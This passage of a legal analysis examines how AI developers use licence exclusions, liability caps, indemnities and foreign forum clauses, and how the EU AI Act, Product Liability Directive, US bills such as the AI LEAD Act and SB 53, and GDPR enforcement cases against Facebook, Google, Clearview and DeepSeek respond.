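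According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including details of how the model was developed. The developer can test the model and work out its architecture from the published files, but only the laboratory knows how the model was trained. The developer must also publish a summary of training data it has never seen. It can write a copyright policy promising to respect publishers' opt-outs in its own future training, but it cannot find out whether the laboratory respected them. Appointing a representative in the Union is much easier.

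Without the records, the developer may not even know which duties apply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations presents *systemic risk*. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

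where tokens are the pieces of text the model learned from. The developer can count the parameters, say 100 billion. If the laboratory used 15 trillion tokens, the result is 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion it is 1.2 × 10^25, and the model has the extra duties. The weights do not reveal which figure is right.

The European Commission relaxes the duties in two situations, but neither fits this case well. A company that modifies a model generally becomes the modified model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then has to document only its changes. The guidelines set no such limit for a company that brings an excluded model into the Union unchanged. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 may omit unavailable information about training data if they disclose and justify the gaps. The laboratory never put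 its model on the Union market, so the developer cannot easily claim that concession.

The AI Office might still be lenient. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. But the developer cannot provide records it does not have, even in a discussion. It also needs a written agreement with its suppliers on access to information, and a laboratory that has refused to serve Europe has little reason to sign one.

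The developer's realistic options are to buy the records, switch to another model or stay out of Spain. The Commission's reading therefore mainly deters companies from bringing excluded models into Europe. If a company brings one in anyway, it bears the duties but cannot perform several of them.

### Clauses that forbid high-risk uses

A licence can also allow a model everywhere but forbid certain uses. Tencent bans "high-stakes automated decisions" in fields such as employment, credit, medicine and law enforcement, a list that overlaps heavily with the AI Act's high-risk uses. Meta forbids using Llama 4 to operate critical infrastructure, so an electricity company is not allowed to manage its grid with the model. Meta also bans discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in employment, but it does not ban ranking CVs as such.

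These bans do not remove the duties on general-purpose models, which apply whatever people use the model for. They matter more for AI systems, because whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended.

Suppose a company sells an office assistant for writing letters and its terms forbid using it in recruitment. The Spanish employer uses it to rank applicants anyway. This changes the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, so the employer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25(1) and would have to test and document the system before ranking anyone. The same rule might apply to an arbitrator who uses a general chatbot.

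Under Article 25(1), a company also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one already on the market. In the second case, the Act lets the companies allocate the duties differently by contract.

Under Article 25(2), the original seller must normally give the new provider information and technical help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A well-drafted ban can therefore move the duties to the customer and free the seller from handing over the documents the customer needs to perform them.

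The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems would limit how far sellers can rely on licences that exclude high-risk uses. The limits would have to be clear and consistent across all the seller's materials, so a ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the seller's examples or marketing promoted the banned use. A system marketed for almost any task without such limits would count as high-risk, particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption against sellers of general-purpose AI, many of which advertise their products for recruitment and other sensitive work.

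The draft seems right about an office assistant whose terms forbid recruitment but whose website shows a recruiter using it to choose candidates, because the seller profits from the forbidden use. It is harsher on a seller that never mentioned recruitment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when a customer's misuse of a product becomes a change of purpose.

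Bans on dangerous uses can also make people safer, but only if the licensor enforces them. Meta says it cannot see what people enter into a downloaded model or what the model produces unless they share it, so it would rarely learn that an employer was using Llama to discriminate. Tencent requires its licensees to put the same bans in their own customers' contracts, which binds more people but does not make violations easier to detect. The rejected applicant in Madrid has signed none of these contracts and usually could not enforce them.

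### Withdrawal or evasion

No rule obliges a laboratory to serve Europe, and European regulators have no grounds for complaint if it really stays out of the market. An exclusion looks more like evasion when the laboratory expects other companies to bring its model to Europeans and uses the clause to leave those companies with the regulatory duties.

By that standard, Meta's clause is not a real withdrawal, because other companies may still sell the models' capabilities to Europeans. It probably fails as evasion too, since Meta would remain the models' provider. The clause mainly burdens European developers, who cannot build on the models. Tencent's terms look much more like a withdrawal, provided the company also tries to keep its model out of the excluded territories.

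An exclusion can also disqualify a developer from the exemption for free and open-source models, which covers technical documentation and the duty to appoint a representative. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model, so a licence that excludes the EU does not qualify. Tencent's licence would also fail because it requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights. If a court rejected a territorial exclusion, the developer could therefore face more duties than if it had used an ordinary open licence.

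### Downloads in the EU

A model's weights may reach Europe without being built into a product. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the Union counts as placing it on the Union market, and the provider is the developer that uploaded it, not the company that hosts the repository. The exception for developers that clearly exclude the Union market appears only in the passage about models supplied outside the Union.

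A software company in Madrid might download a model from a public repository, although the licence excludes the EU, and build a product on it. The model's developer would cite the licence to argue that it never supplied the Union market. The Commission could answer that the developer let anyone in Madrid download the files. That answer is persuasive if the developer's only precaution was a sentence in the licence, but weaker if the developer checked users' locations before allowing downloads and the Madrid company lied about its own.

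The Madrid company has no permission to use the model, but the developer's remedies are uncertain because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. If the model were Tencent's, a breach of contract claim would be awkward, because the agreement by its terms does not apply in the EU. The same wording could also prevent Tencent from relying on its Hong Kong forum clause or its liability disclaimer if the company sued it in Spain. Tencent could point to another clause, under which anyone who uses the model accepts the agreement.

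The Commission can require a provider to recall a model, but a recall does not delete the copies people have already saved. Regulators would then have to find the European companies using those copies and act against their products one by one.

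## Liability waivers and the laws that void them

A company that does not exclude Europe from its licence can still limit what its customers recover if the product harms them. Legislators can respond with an *anti-waiver rule*, which makes contract terms unenforceable if they give up or limit certain rights. These rules differ in whom they protect, and few mention clauses that send disputes to a foreign court.

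### What a cap, a waiver and an indemnity do

In a *waiver*, a party gives up a right altogether, such as the right to sue for negligence or to join a class action, whereas a *cap*, like the one in the Spanish employer's licence, limits how much one side can recover from the other.

An *indemnity* makes one side pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other. Suppose the licence also requires the employer to indemnify the developer. If the rejected applicant in Madrid sues the developer and wins €30,000, and the developer spends €50,000 on lawyers, the employer owes the developer €80,000.

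The applicant agreed to none of these terms, so they do not reduce what she can claim. They also do not stop Spain's regulator from fining the developer. But an indemnity requires the employer to reimburse the developer for the cost of its mistakes, which gives the developer less reason to fix them and the employer a reason to hope that the applicant loses. It is less certain that the developer can pass on a regulator's fine, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse someone for deliberate wrongdoing.

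### The terms of 86 AI products

For *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026) started with a venture-capital firm's ranking of the fifty most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. The professors then removed some products, including those that relied on private documents or only supplied infrastructure, which left 86. At least two assistants coded each set of terms by hand, and the professors resolved any differences.

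| Term | Products (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of governing law | 79 | 91.9% |
| Named place for disputes | 70 | 81.4% |
| Arbitration | 47 | 54.7% |
| Class-action waiver | 44 | 51.2% |
| Waiver of negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Exclusion of some kinds of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Cap or fixed sum for damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Indemnity from the user | 75 | 87.2% |

The terms of 24 products capped liability at the amount the user had paid, so someone on a free plan could recover nothing. Seven others set only a fixed cap, between $50 and $500. Most of the rest combined the two methods.

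Some findings favour users. AI companies use arbitration clauses and class-action waivers less often than the 100 companies in other industries that the law professor Andrea Boyack surveyed earlier. She found arbitration clauses in 66 per cent of online terms and class-action waivers in 65 per cent. Of the 47 AI products with arbitration clauses, 36 let people take some claims to court, usually small claims. Only one product's terms expressly made users bear the costs of a dispute.

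Most terms that address ownership let users own what the tool produces, but they also tend to leave users with the legal risk. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, a summary of the study, 69.8 per cent of the terms require users to pay if their use of the service leads to a copyright claim against the company. Only two companies promised to cover users when the tool's output infringed somebody's copyright. In early 2023 the image generator Midjourney already gave users ownership of their images but warned those who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you".

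There is little sign that the companies chose their governing law and courts to get permissive AI rules. California law was the most common choice, with 36 products, and 33 named a court or other venue in Northern California. Many AI companies have their offices there, and California regulates AI more strictly than most American states. Some drafters seem to have given the choice no thought. Janitor AI's terms referred to a nonexistent "Netherlands County" in California, and Adept AI published a template without filling in the governing law.

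Nineteen products named a place outside the United States, such as Singapore for the photo editor Pixlr. Newman and Sawicki think American courts would probably not enforce these clauses, but the rulings on Lloyd's investors and cruise passengers suggest courts often would. The study cites research by the law professor John Coyle, who found that federal courts enforced forum clauses in 88 per cent of 658 decisions, though that figure does not separate out clauses choosing foreign courts.

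The survey gives an obscure website the same weight as ChatGPT. It also leaves out products sold mainly through private contracts, so it is weak evidence about licences like the Spanish employer's, where a large customer may have negotiated a higher cap.

### Differences between the large companies

The best-known companies' terms differed considerably in the 2025 sample. OpenAI let users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the terms. Microsoft required individual arbitration for its Copilot assistant, except for small claims and intellectual property disputes, and applied the law of the American user's home state. Adobe capped damages for its image generator Firefly at the greater of $100 or three months' payments, but was also one of the two companies that promised to indemnify users. Anthropic's terms made the use of Claude "solely at your own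 risk".

European users often get different terms. For users in the European Economic Area, Google's general terms, which also cover its Gemini chatbot, apply the law of the user's own country and let people sue in their local courts. The woman in Seville who subscribes to a Texan company's chatbot would have much of that protection even if the company's terms denied it. A 2019 EU directive on digital content also entitles her to a service that works as promised, and she cannot waive that right before reporting a fault. The warranty exclusions in the terms of 84 of the 86 products would therefore not defeat her claim.

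Small businesses have fewer such rights. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to void unfair terms that a supplier of AI components imposed on a small company, but the final Act omits this rule, so the self-employed translator in Valencia must rely on general contract law.

### The EU's ban on limiting product liability

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Article 15 prohibits any contract term or national law that limits or excludes this liability towards the injured person. The 1985 directive contained a similar ban, but lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software.

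Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. The Spanish employer is a company, so Article 15 does not affect the cap in its licence. The applicant is an individual, but under the directive's preamble neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough for a claim, so she could have a claim to waive only if the rejection made her ill.

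The directive also permits one waiver between companies. A manufacturer that builds a small software company's component into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company if the component is defective. The waiver does not affect the injured person's rights.

A foreign forum clause is harder to overcome. Suppose a self-employed physiotherapist in Valencia buys an AI-controlled exercise machine for her clinic from a Texan manufacturer, and it breaks her wrist. The manufacturer's terms cap damages at $100 and choose the courts of Texas. A Spanish judge who heard the case would have to ignore the cap. But Article 15 does not mention courts, and because the physiotherapist bought the machine for her work, she cannot use a consumer's right to sue at home. She would have to argue, as the sales agent successfully did in Germany, that the forum clause would take away a mandatory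 European right. If that argument failed, she would have to sue in Texas, where Article 15 does not bind the court. A Texas judge might still refuse to apply the cap if Spanish law would have governed without the manufacturer's terms and the cap offended a fundamental Spanish policy.

The directive gives her an easier route because, if a manufacturer is outside the Union, its importer and authorised representative are also liable. She could sue either of them in the Union, and the manufacturer's forum clause would not normally protect a company that was not a party to it. The directive defines representatives broadly enough that a foreign developer's representative under the AI Act could plausibly be liable too. Anyone taking that role should probably ask the developer for an indemnity.

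### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would let people sue AI developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. Section 201 would bar developers from including any term in their contracts with deployers that waives a right, unreasonably limits liability or "proscribes any forum or procedure". The same ban would cover the terms and conditions that developers and deployers give users.

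"Proscribes" means forbids, so the ban plainly covers a clause that gives Singapore's courts exclusive jurisdiction, since that clause forbids suing anywhere else. It would also cover class-action waivers. A clause that offered Singapore as an extra option might survive, unless the drafters meant "prescribes". The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, uses the same word. American courts have enforced clauses that require cruise passengers to sue in Italy, where liability caps that are void in Miami may apply. On either reading of the ban, they could not do the same to AI users.

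It is less certain that the bill would void arbitration clauses. In 2012 the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though a federal statute on credit repair voided waivers of consumers' rights, because Congress had not clearly ruled out arbitration. The bill's phrase "any forum or procedure" is broader than the wording of that statute, but naming arbitration would avoid the argument. Newman and Sawicki describe another bill, introduced in July 2025 by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, that would create a right to sue for misuse of personal data and expressly void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers for such claims. It would not void liability caps or foreign forum clauses, so a company could still limit a successful claim to $50.

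The AI LEAD Act bans liability caps only if they are unreasonable, and it does not define the word. A $100 cap on a claim over a child's serious injury would be hard to defend, while a cap based on fees in a contract between two large companies might survive. The bill covers harm to businesses, but it lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may bring the new federal claim. A company might have to sue under state law, where section 201 would still protect it from an unreasonable cap.

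The bill also covers developers outside the jurisdiction of American courts. Suppose an employer in Houston uses CV-ranking software from a developer in Singapore, and a defect in the software keeps an applicant from getting a job. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so she might have a claim that the European directive would not give her. If the court had no jurisdiction over the developer, she could recover from the employer everything the developer would have owed. The employer could then seek reimbursement from the developer.

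Suppose she wins $200,000 and the licence between the two companies caps the developer's liability at $50,000 under Singapore law. An American court would have to disregard the cap if it was unreasonable. But the developer's assets are in Singapore, whose courts would have no duty to follow section 201 and would probably apply the cap. The employer would then bear $150,000 of the loss. That is reasonable for a large employer that chose a distant supplier, since it could have insisted on insurance or bought elsewhere, but a small shop may not have had that choice.

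Before selling in the United States, a foreign developer would also have to appoint an agent there to receive court papers. If it did not, the attorney general could ask a court to keep its products off the market. With an agent in place, claimants would not have to serve papers abroad. But the bill does not state that appointing an agent means accepting the jurisdiction of American courts, and the agent would not have to pay a judgment.

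The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

### A clause that California vetoed and New York dropped

California nearly adopted an anti-waiver rule for the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have voided any contract term that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of a liability" under the bill, or that shifted the liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

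A clause sending disputes to Singapore arguably burdens enforcement, but this part of the rule would have had little effect, because the bill gave the attorney general the power to sue over violations and no customer's contract could have sent that lawsuit abroad. The ban on shifting liability would have mattered more, because it would have stopped a developer from making its customers reimburse it for what it had to pay.

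A developer could still have tried to get around that ban by arbitrating in Singapore. If the arbitrators had ordered a Californian customer to reimburse it, the developer would have needed an American court to collect from assets in California. The bill called such terms void "as a matter of public policy", which would have given the customer a better argument than most under the New York Convention's public policy exception, although American courts read that exception narrowly. The wording would not have protected any money the customer kept in Singapore.

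A developer can also avoid liability without a contract term by putting a risky model in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. The bill would have required courts to hold affiliated companies liable together if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and that structure would have frustrated recovery.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Legislature's *A. 6453* (March 2025), had nearly identical rules on waivers and subsidiaries. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), omits both, lets developers argue that somebody else was responsible for any harm, and gives victims no right to sue. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats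 New York’s to Finish Line* attributes the weakening of both states' laws to compromises amid intense lobbying by large AI companies.

Losing the anti-waiver clause probably matters less than losing the liability it was meant to protect. New York caps penalties at $3 million per violation, and a developer with more than $500 million in revenue has little need for its customers to cover that. But if New York later lets victims sue, it will need to restore the clause.

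### Contracts that silence safety staff

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). This was a year after the veto and the same day that the AI LEAD Act reached the Senate. California Legislature's *SB 53* regulates another kind of contract term by forbidding frontier developers to make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents certain employees from disclosing dangers. Gluck explains that, to be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

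The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of law-breaking. SB 1047 would also have covered company officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The RAISE Act has no rules on whistleblowers.

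Suppose a safety researcher at a laboratory in San Francisco has a confidentiality agreement that names the courts of Singapore. SB 53 bars the laboratory from using the agreement to stop her from reporting, but the choice of court falls under Section 925 of California's Labor Code. That section lets employees who mainly live and work in the state void terms that send their California disputes elsewhere or deprive them of California law, unless their own lawyers negotiated those terms. If the laboratory sued her in Singapore first, neither statute would bind the judge there, though the laboratory would risk a penalty or a lawsuit in California for trying to silence her.

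A colleague in the London office probably could not rely on either statute, because California's employment laws generally do not cover people who work abroad. She could instead rely on an English rule that voids any agreement that would prevent a worker from making a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law.

### When companies keep void terms

A term can stay in a contract even after a law voids it. California has voided most agreements not to compete since 1872, yet employers there kept asking workers to sign them, and Newman and Sawicki cite evidence that such agreements still discourage people from changing jobs. Someone who reads that a chatbot company owes at most $100 may never ask a lawyer whether the cap is valid. Requiring companies to make the term more prominent could worsen the problem, because one experiment found that disclosing an unenforceable term made people more likely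 to believe it was enforceable.

The two professors therefore want legislators to consider penalising companies that keep using void terms, especially several at once. Congress did something similar in 2016, when it passed a statute that voids standard terms punishing customers for bad reviews and makes it illegal to offer them. The AI LEAD Act would follow this model by letting individuals sue over a banned term itself and letting the federal attorney general seek civil penalties.

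Penalties can also work when a contract sends disputes to a foreign court. A court in Singapore may enforce a clause that American law voids, but it cannot stop an American regulator from fining the company for writing it if the company has assets or customers in the United States.

A company can write separate terms for each market, as Google does for Europe, if it objects that its worldwide terms contain a clause that is lawful elsewhere. Many companies instead add that a cap applies only "to the extent permitted by law". That phrase may keep the term technically valid, but an injured user must still work out what the law permits, so a statute that accepted the phrase as compliance would achieve very little.

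## What data protection shows

Companies were using most of these methods under European privacy law long before the AI Act existed. The EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with the GDPR in May 2018. Under these laws, companies have chosen foreign law in their terms, changed which group company signs them, picked the country of their European headquarters, or kept no office in Europe.

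### Amazon's choice of Luxembourg law

Amazon's Luxembourg company sold goods to Austrians through a German-language website, on terms that chose Luxembourg law. An Austrian consumer association, Verein für Konsumenteninformation (VKI), sued to stop it using that clause and others. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Electronic commerce and contractual obligations* (2024) summarises the court's 2016 ruling that such a clause is unfair if it misleads consumers about their legal protection at home. Agence Europe's *Amazon concedes and changes general terms of sale* reports that Amazon rewrote the clause after an adviser to the court criticised it, but before the judgment.

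The Austrian judges also asked whether Amazon had to follow only Luxembourg's data protection law or also that of each country whose consumers it targeted (Inforrm, 2016). Austrian data protection law applied if Amazon used the data in the context of an establishment in Austria, meaning a stable operation there, regardless of the contract's governing-law clause. Amazon might still have avoided Austrian law by having no office in Austria.

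The GDPR closed much of that gap. Article 3 covers companies established in the Union and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Melcher points out that this rule would be redundant if a company could avoid the regulation by choosing foreign law.

### A contract that the Commission wrote

Contracts can also extend the GDPR's protection abroad. Suppose the Texan developer runs its CV-ranking system on its own servers and the Spanish employer sends it the applicants' CVs. If no other arrangement covers the transfer and the GDPR does not already apply to the developer, the two companies can sign the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, set out in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021).

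Clause 17 requires the companies to choose the law of a member state that lets outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit. Clause 18 requires disputes to go to the courts of a member state, and lets the people whose data the companies transfer sue where they live. Under Clause 13, the developer submits to the European regulator and agrees to answer its questions and accept audits. The companies can keep Singapore law for the rest of their licence, but they may not add terms that contradict the clauses, even indirectly.

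These clauses give the rejected applicant in Madrid rights that the licence does not. If the developer leaked her CV or used it for its own purposes, she could sue it in Spain, even though she never signed the contract, and claim for distress as well as financial loss. She could also sue the employer, which is liable to her for the developer's breaches, so she would not have to collect damages in Texas. The liability cap would not bind her. Under Commission guidance, such caps may not weaken the clauses between the two companies either, so the employer might recover more from the developer for a data leak than for a discriminatory ranking.

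The Commission allows more freedom when data comes from abroad and is sent back. If a Texan recruiter hires a company in Spain to process its CVs, the clauses for returning the data let the two parties choose the courts of any country, and any law that allows third parties to enforce the contract.

Even a contract written by a regulator binds only its signatories. The campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. Fortune (2016) reported his objection that the standard contract clauses gave Europeans no adequate way to complain if an American agency tapped their data. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the clauses, but required companies to check whether the law of the destination lets the recipient keep its promises. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers that relied on the clauses.

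### Facebook and Google change the contracting company

Until 2018, Facebook's users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish company. The GDPR covers companies established in the EU even when their customers live elsewhere, so it would have protected users in Brazil and India too. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* reports that a month before the GDPR took effect, Facebook confirmed plans to move 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its American company. Its 370 million European users stayed with the Irish one.

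The users Facebook moved could no longer complain to Ireland's regulator or sue in Irish courts, and came under weaker American privacy law. Facebook said that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere and that it made the change because EU law required specific wording in privacy notices. But a company can withdraw a privacy setting at any time, and no European regulator could fine Facebook for withdrawing one from a user in Brazil. LinkedIn moved its non-European users in the same way.

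In February 2020, after Brexit, Google told its British users that their contract would move from its Irish company to its American one. They lost less than Facebook's users in Brazil, because the United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law and its own regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces it. They mainly lost protection against later changes to British law. In 2025 Parliament relaxed the British restrictions on fully automated decisions, but a contract with Google Ireland would probably have kept the EU's version in force for these users.

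NDTV's *Google users in UK said to lose EU data protection* cites people familiar with the plan as saying that Google was unsure whether Britain would keep following the GDPR. Google considered using a British subsidiary but decided against it. The move was also expected to make it easier for British police to obtain users' data, through an American statute on such requests. Facebook announced the same change for its British users that December, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Facebook’s UK users shift from remit of Dublin HQ* (2020).

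New terms alone may not take a company outside the GDPR. In Prospect's *What Google’s new post-Brexit data plans could mean for your privacy* (2020), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the charity Privacy International argues that the GDPR would still apply if Google Ireland in practice kept deciding how to use the data. On that view, which seems right given the wording of Article 3, a company would also have to move those decisions to an entity outside the EU.

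### Ireland as the lead regulator

A company with a *main establishment* in the Union deals mostly with one privacy regulator, called its lead authority. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the Union, unless another of its European offices decides why and how it uses personal data. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. If the woman in Seville complained to Spain's regulator about Facebook, the case would go to the Irish regulator, which would investigate and send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they objected and the regulators could not agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, would decide by vote.

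An office in Dublin does not by itself make Ireland's regulator a company's lead authority under EU data protection law. In January 2019 France's regulator fined Google €50 million, reasoning that it could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about processing users' data. Google's Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data that same week. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board confirmed that a company has no main establishment in the EU, and therefore no lead authority, if it makes all its decisions about data processing elsewhere.

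Critics have long accused Ireland of being slow and lenient. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 164 major cross-border cases in which Ireland was the lead authority and found draft decisions in only four. Of the nine disputes the Board settled by vote between 2020 and 2023, eight concerned Irish drafts. Several fines rose sharply afterwards:

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
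|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy notices (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising terms (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers to the United States (2023) | none | €1.2 billion |

In the case about its advertising terms, Facebook tried to use a contract to avoid asking for consent. When the GDPR took effect, it asked users to accept terms that described personalised advertising as part of its service. It then argued that it could use their data because it needed the data to perform the contract. In its draft decision, the Irish regulator accepted that Facebook could in principle rely on this argument and proposed a fine only for explaining it badly, but the Board rejected the argument.

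Ireland has a reasonable defence. Its regulator said the 2021 figures left out complaints it had resolved without a draft decision. It also handles the largest companies, so disputes were likely to concentrate there. WhatsApp has challenged the Board's decision in the EU courts, which may yet find that the Irish draft was closer to the law. According to a January 2026 survey by the law firm DLA Piper, GDPR fines across Europe totalled about €7.1 billion, of which Ireland had imposed just over €4 billion. It had collected only about €20 million, largely because companies appeal and Irish law makes them pay only after the courts have confirmed a fine. Ireland can also act quickly. In August 2024 it went to court within weeks of learning that X was training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using their data.

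The delays are harder to defend than the fines. The Board can correct an Irish draft decision and, as an EU court confirmed in January 2025, order a wider investigation, but only once Ireland has produced a draft. In the meantime, a company can keep doing what the complaint is about.

A regulation that the EU adopted in November 2025 will address this from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. It will also have to share its view of the main issues with other regulators earlier. Companies can still choose their lead authority by choosing where in the EU to run their European business.

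### Clearview's uncollected fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the company holds tens of billions of images. Police and national security agencies upload a picture and receive images of similar faces with related information. Because Clearview has no European office, it has no lead authority, and every national regulator can act against it.

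Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. None of these regulators has reported receiving any money. Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, and American courts generally refuse to collect foreign fines. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025 Schrems's organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could make it risky for Clearview's managers to travel to Europe.

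In the United Kingdom, Clearview also disputes whether the regulator, the ICO, had any power over it. *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025) describes the £7.5 million fine and the enforcement notice that the ICO issued in May 2022. A lower tribunal cancelled both in 2023 because Clearview served foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that monitoring behaviour can include automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no human watches anyone. It also held that the GDPR covers a company whose work relates to its customers' monitoring, so a buyer's actions can bring its supplier under the law. The case was to return to the lower tribunal, which had not yet decided whether Clearview broke the rules.

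The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026. The appeal concerns the reach of both the British and the EU regulation (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the issues as described by Privacy International, which supports the regulator. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone or that its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and argues that services to foreign governments are exempt. Privacy International answers that only the governments themselves could claim such an exemption.

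Clearview is fighting foreign orders, which suggests that they have some effect. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. Americans can at least sue Clearview where it has assets, but even they have had difficulty. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that an appeals court overturned a class settlement whose benefits for a nationwide group the court considered "meager".

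### Italy against DeepSeek and OpenAI

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025, under terms that chose Chinese law and courts. Italy's privacy regulator asked what data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The choice of Chinese law and courts did not affect the order, because the regulator had not agreed to the terms and people in Italy were using the service. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores before the order. A regulator can put pressure on a company like DeepSeek through the stores that distribute its app, but it cannot do this with Clearview.

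Italy's earlier case against OpenAI shows how a company can change its regulator by opening an office. Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, when OpenAI had no European establishment. During the investigation, OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users' data. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI challenged in court, and passed the file to the Irish regulator for any violations that continued after the move. An AI company can still arrange to have one European privacy regulator instead of many.

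### What the AI Act changes

Like the GDPR, the AI Act applies whatever law the contract names, but it has no equivalent of the GDPR's standard contractual clauses. The AI Office may recommend model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but these terms are voluntary, and the Act does not require them to give the applicant in Madrid a claim.

Changing the contracting company will not help a developer that keeps serving people in Europe, but it can remove protection from people elsewhere. Suppose the Spanish employer also recruits in Mexico. If staff in Madrid rank the Mexican applicants, the employer is a deployer in the Union, so the Act applies. If a Mexican subsidiary ranks them and uses the results only in Mexico, the Act probably does not apply. This arrangement is much like Facebook's move in 2018, and it is defensible if the subsidiary really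 does its own hiring, since Mexico can make its own rules.

The Act differs most from the GDPR in its choice of regulator. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and most systems that a company builds on its own model, wherever the company has its European headquarters and even if it has none. The company therefore cannot choose a lenient national authority. But if the AI Office is slow, no board of other regulators can vote to overrule it. A laboratory's lead privacy authority, often Ireland's, also still oversees its use of personal data.

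For other high-risk systems, such as the Texan developer's, the Act has no lead authority, so Spain can investigate a system sold there without waiting for Ireland. The employer and the applicant then depend on how many inspectors and engineers Spain employs. A national authority with few of either may leave alone a system that its neighbours would stop.

A company with no presence in Europe can still refuse to pay a fine, and in one respect the AI Act covers fewer such companies than the GDPR. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. But the ban doesn't cover Clearview if it sells only to American police who use the results only in America, because it has then put nothing on the Union market and nobody uses its output in the Union. The GDPR can still apply because Clearview monitors people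 in Europe, which doesn't bring a company under the AI Act.

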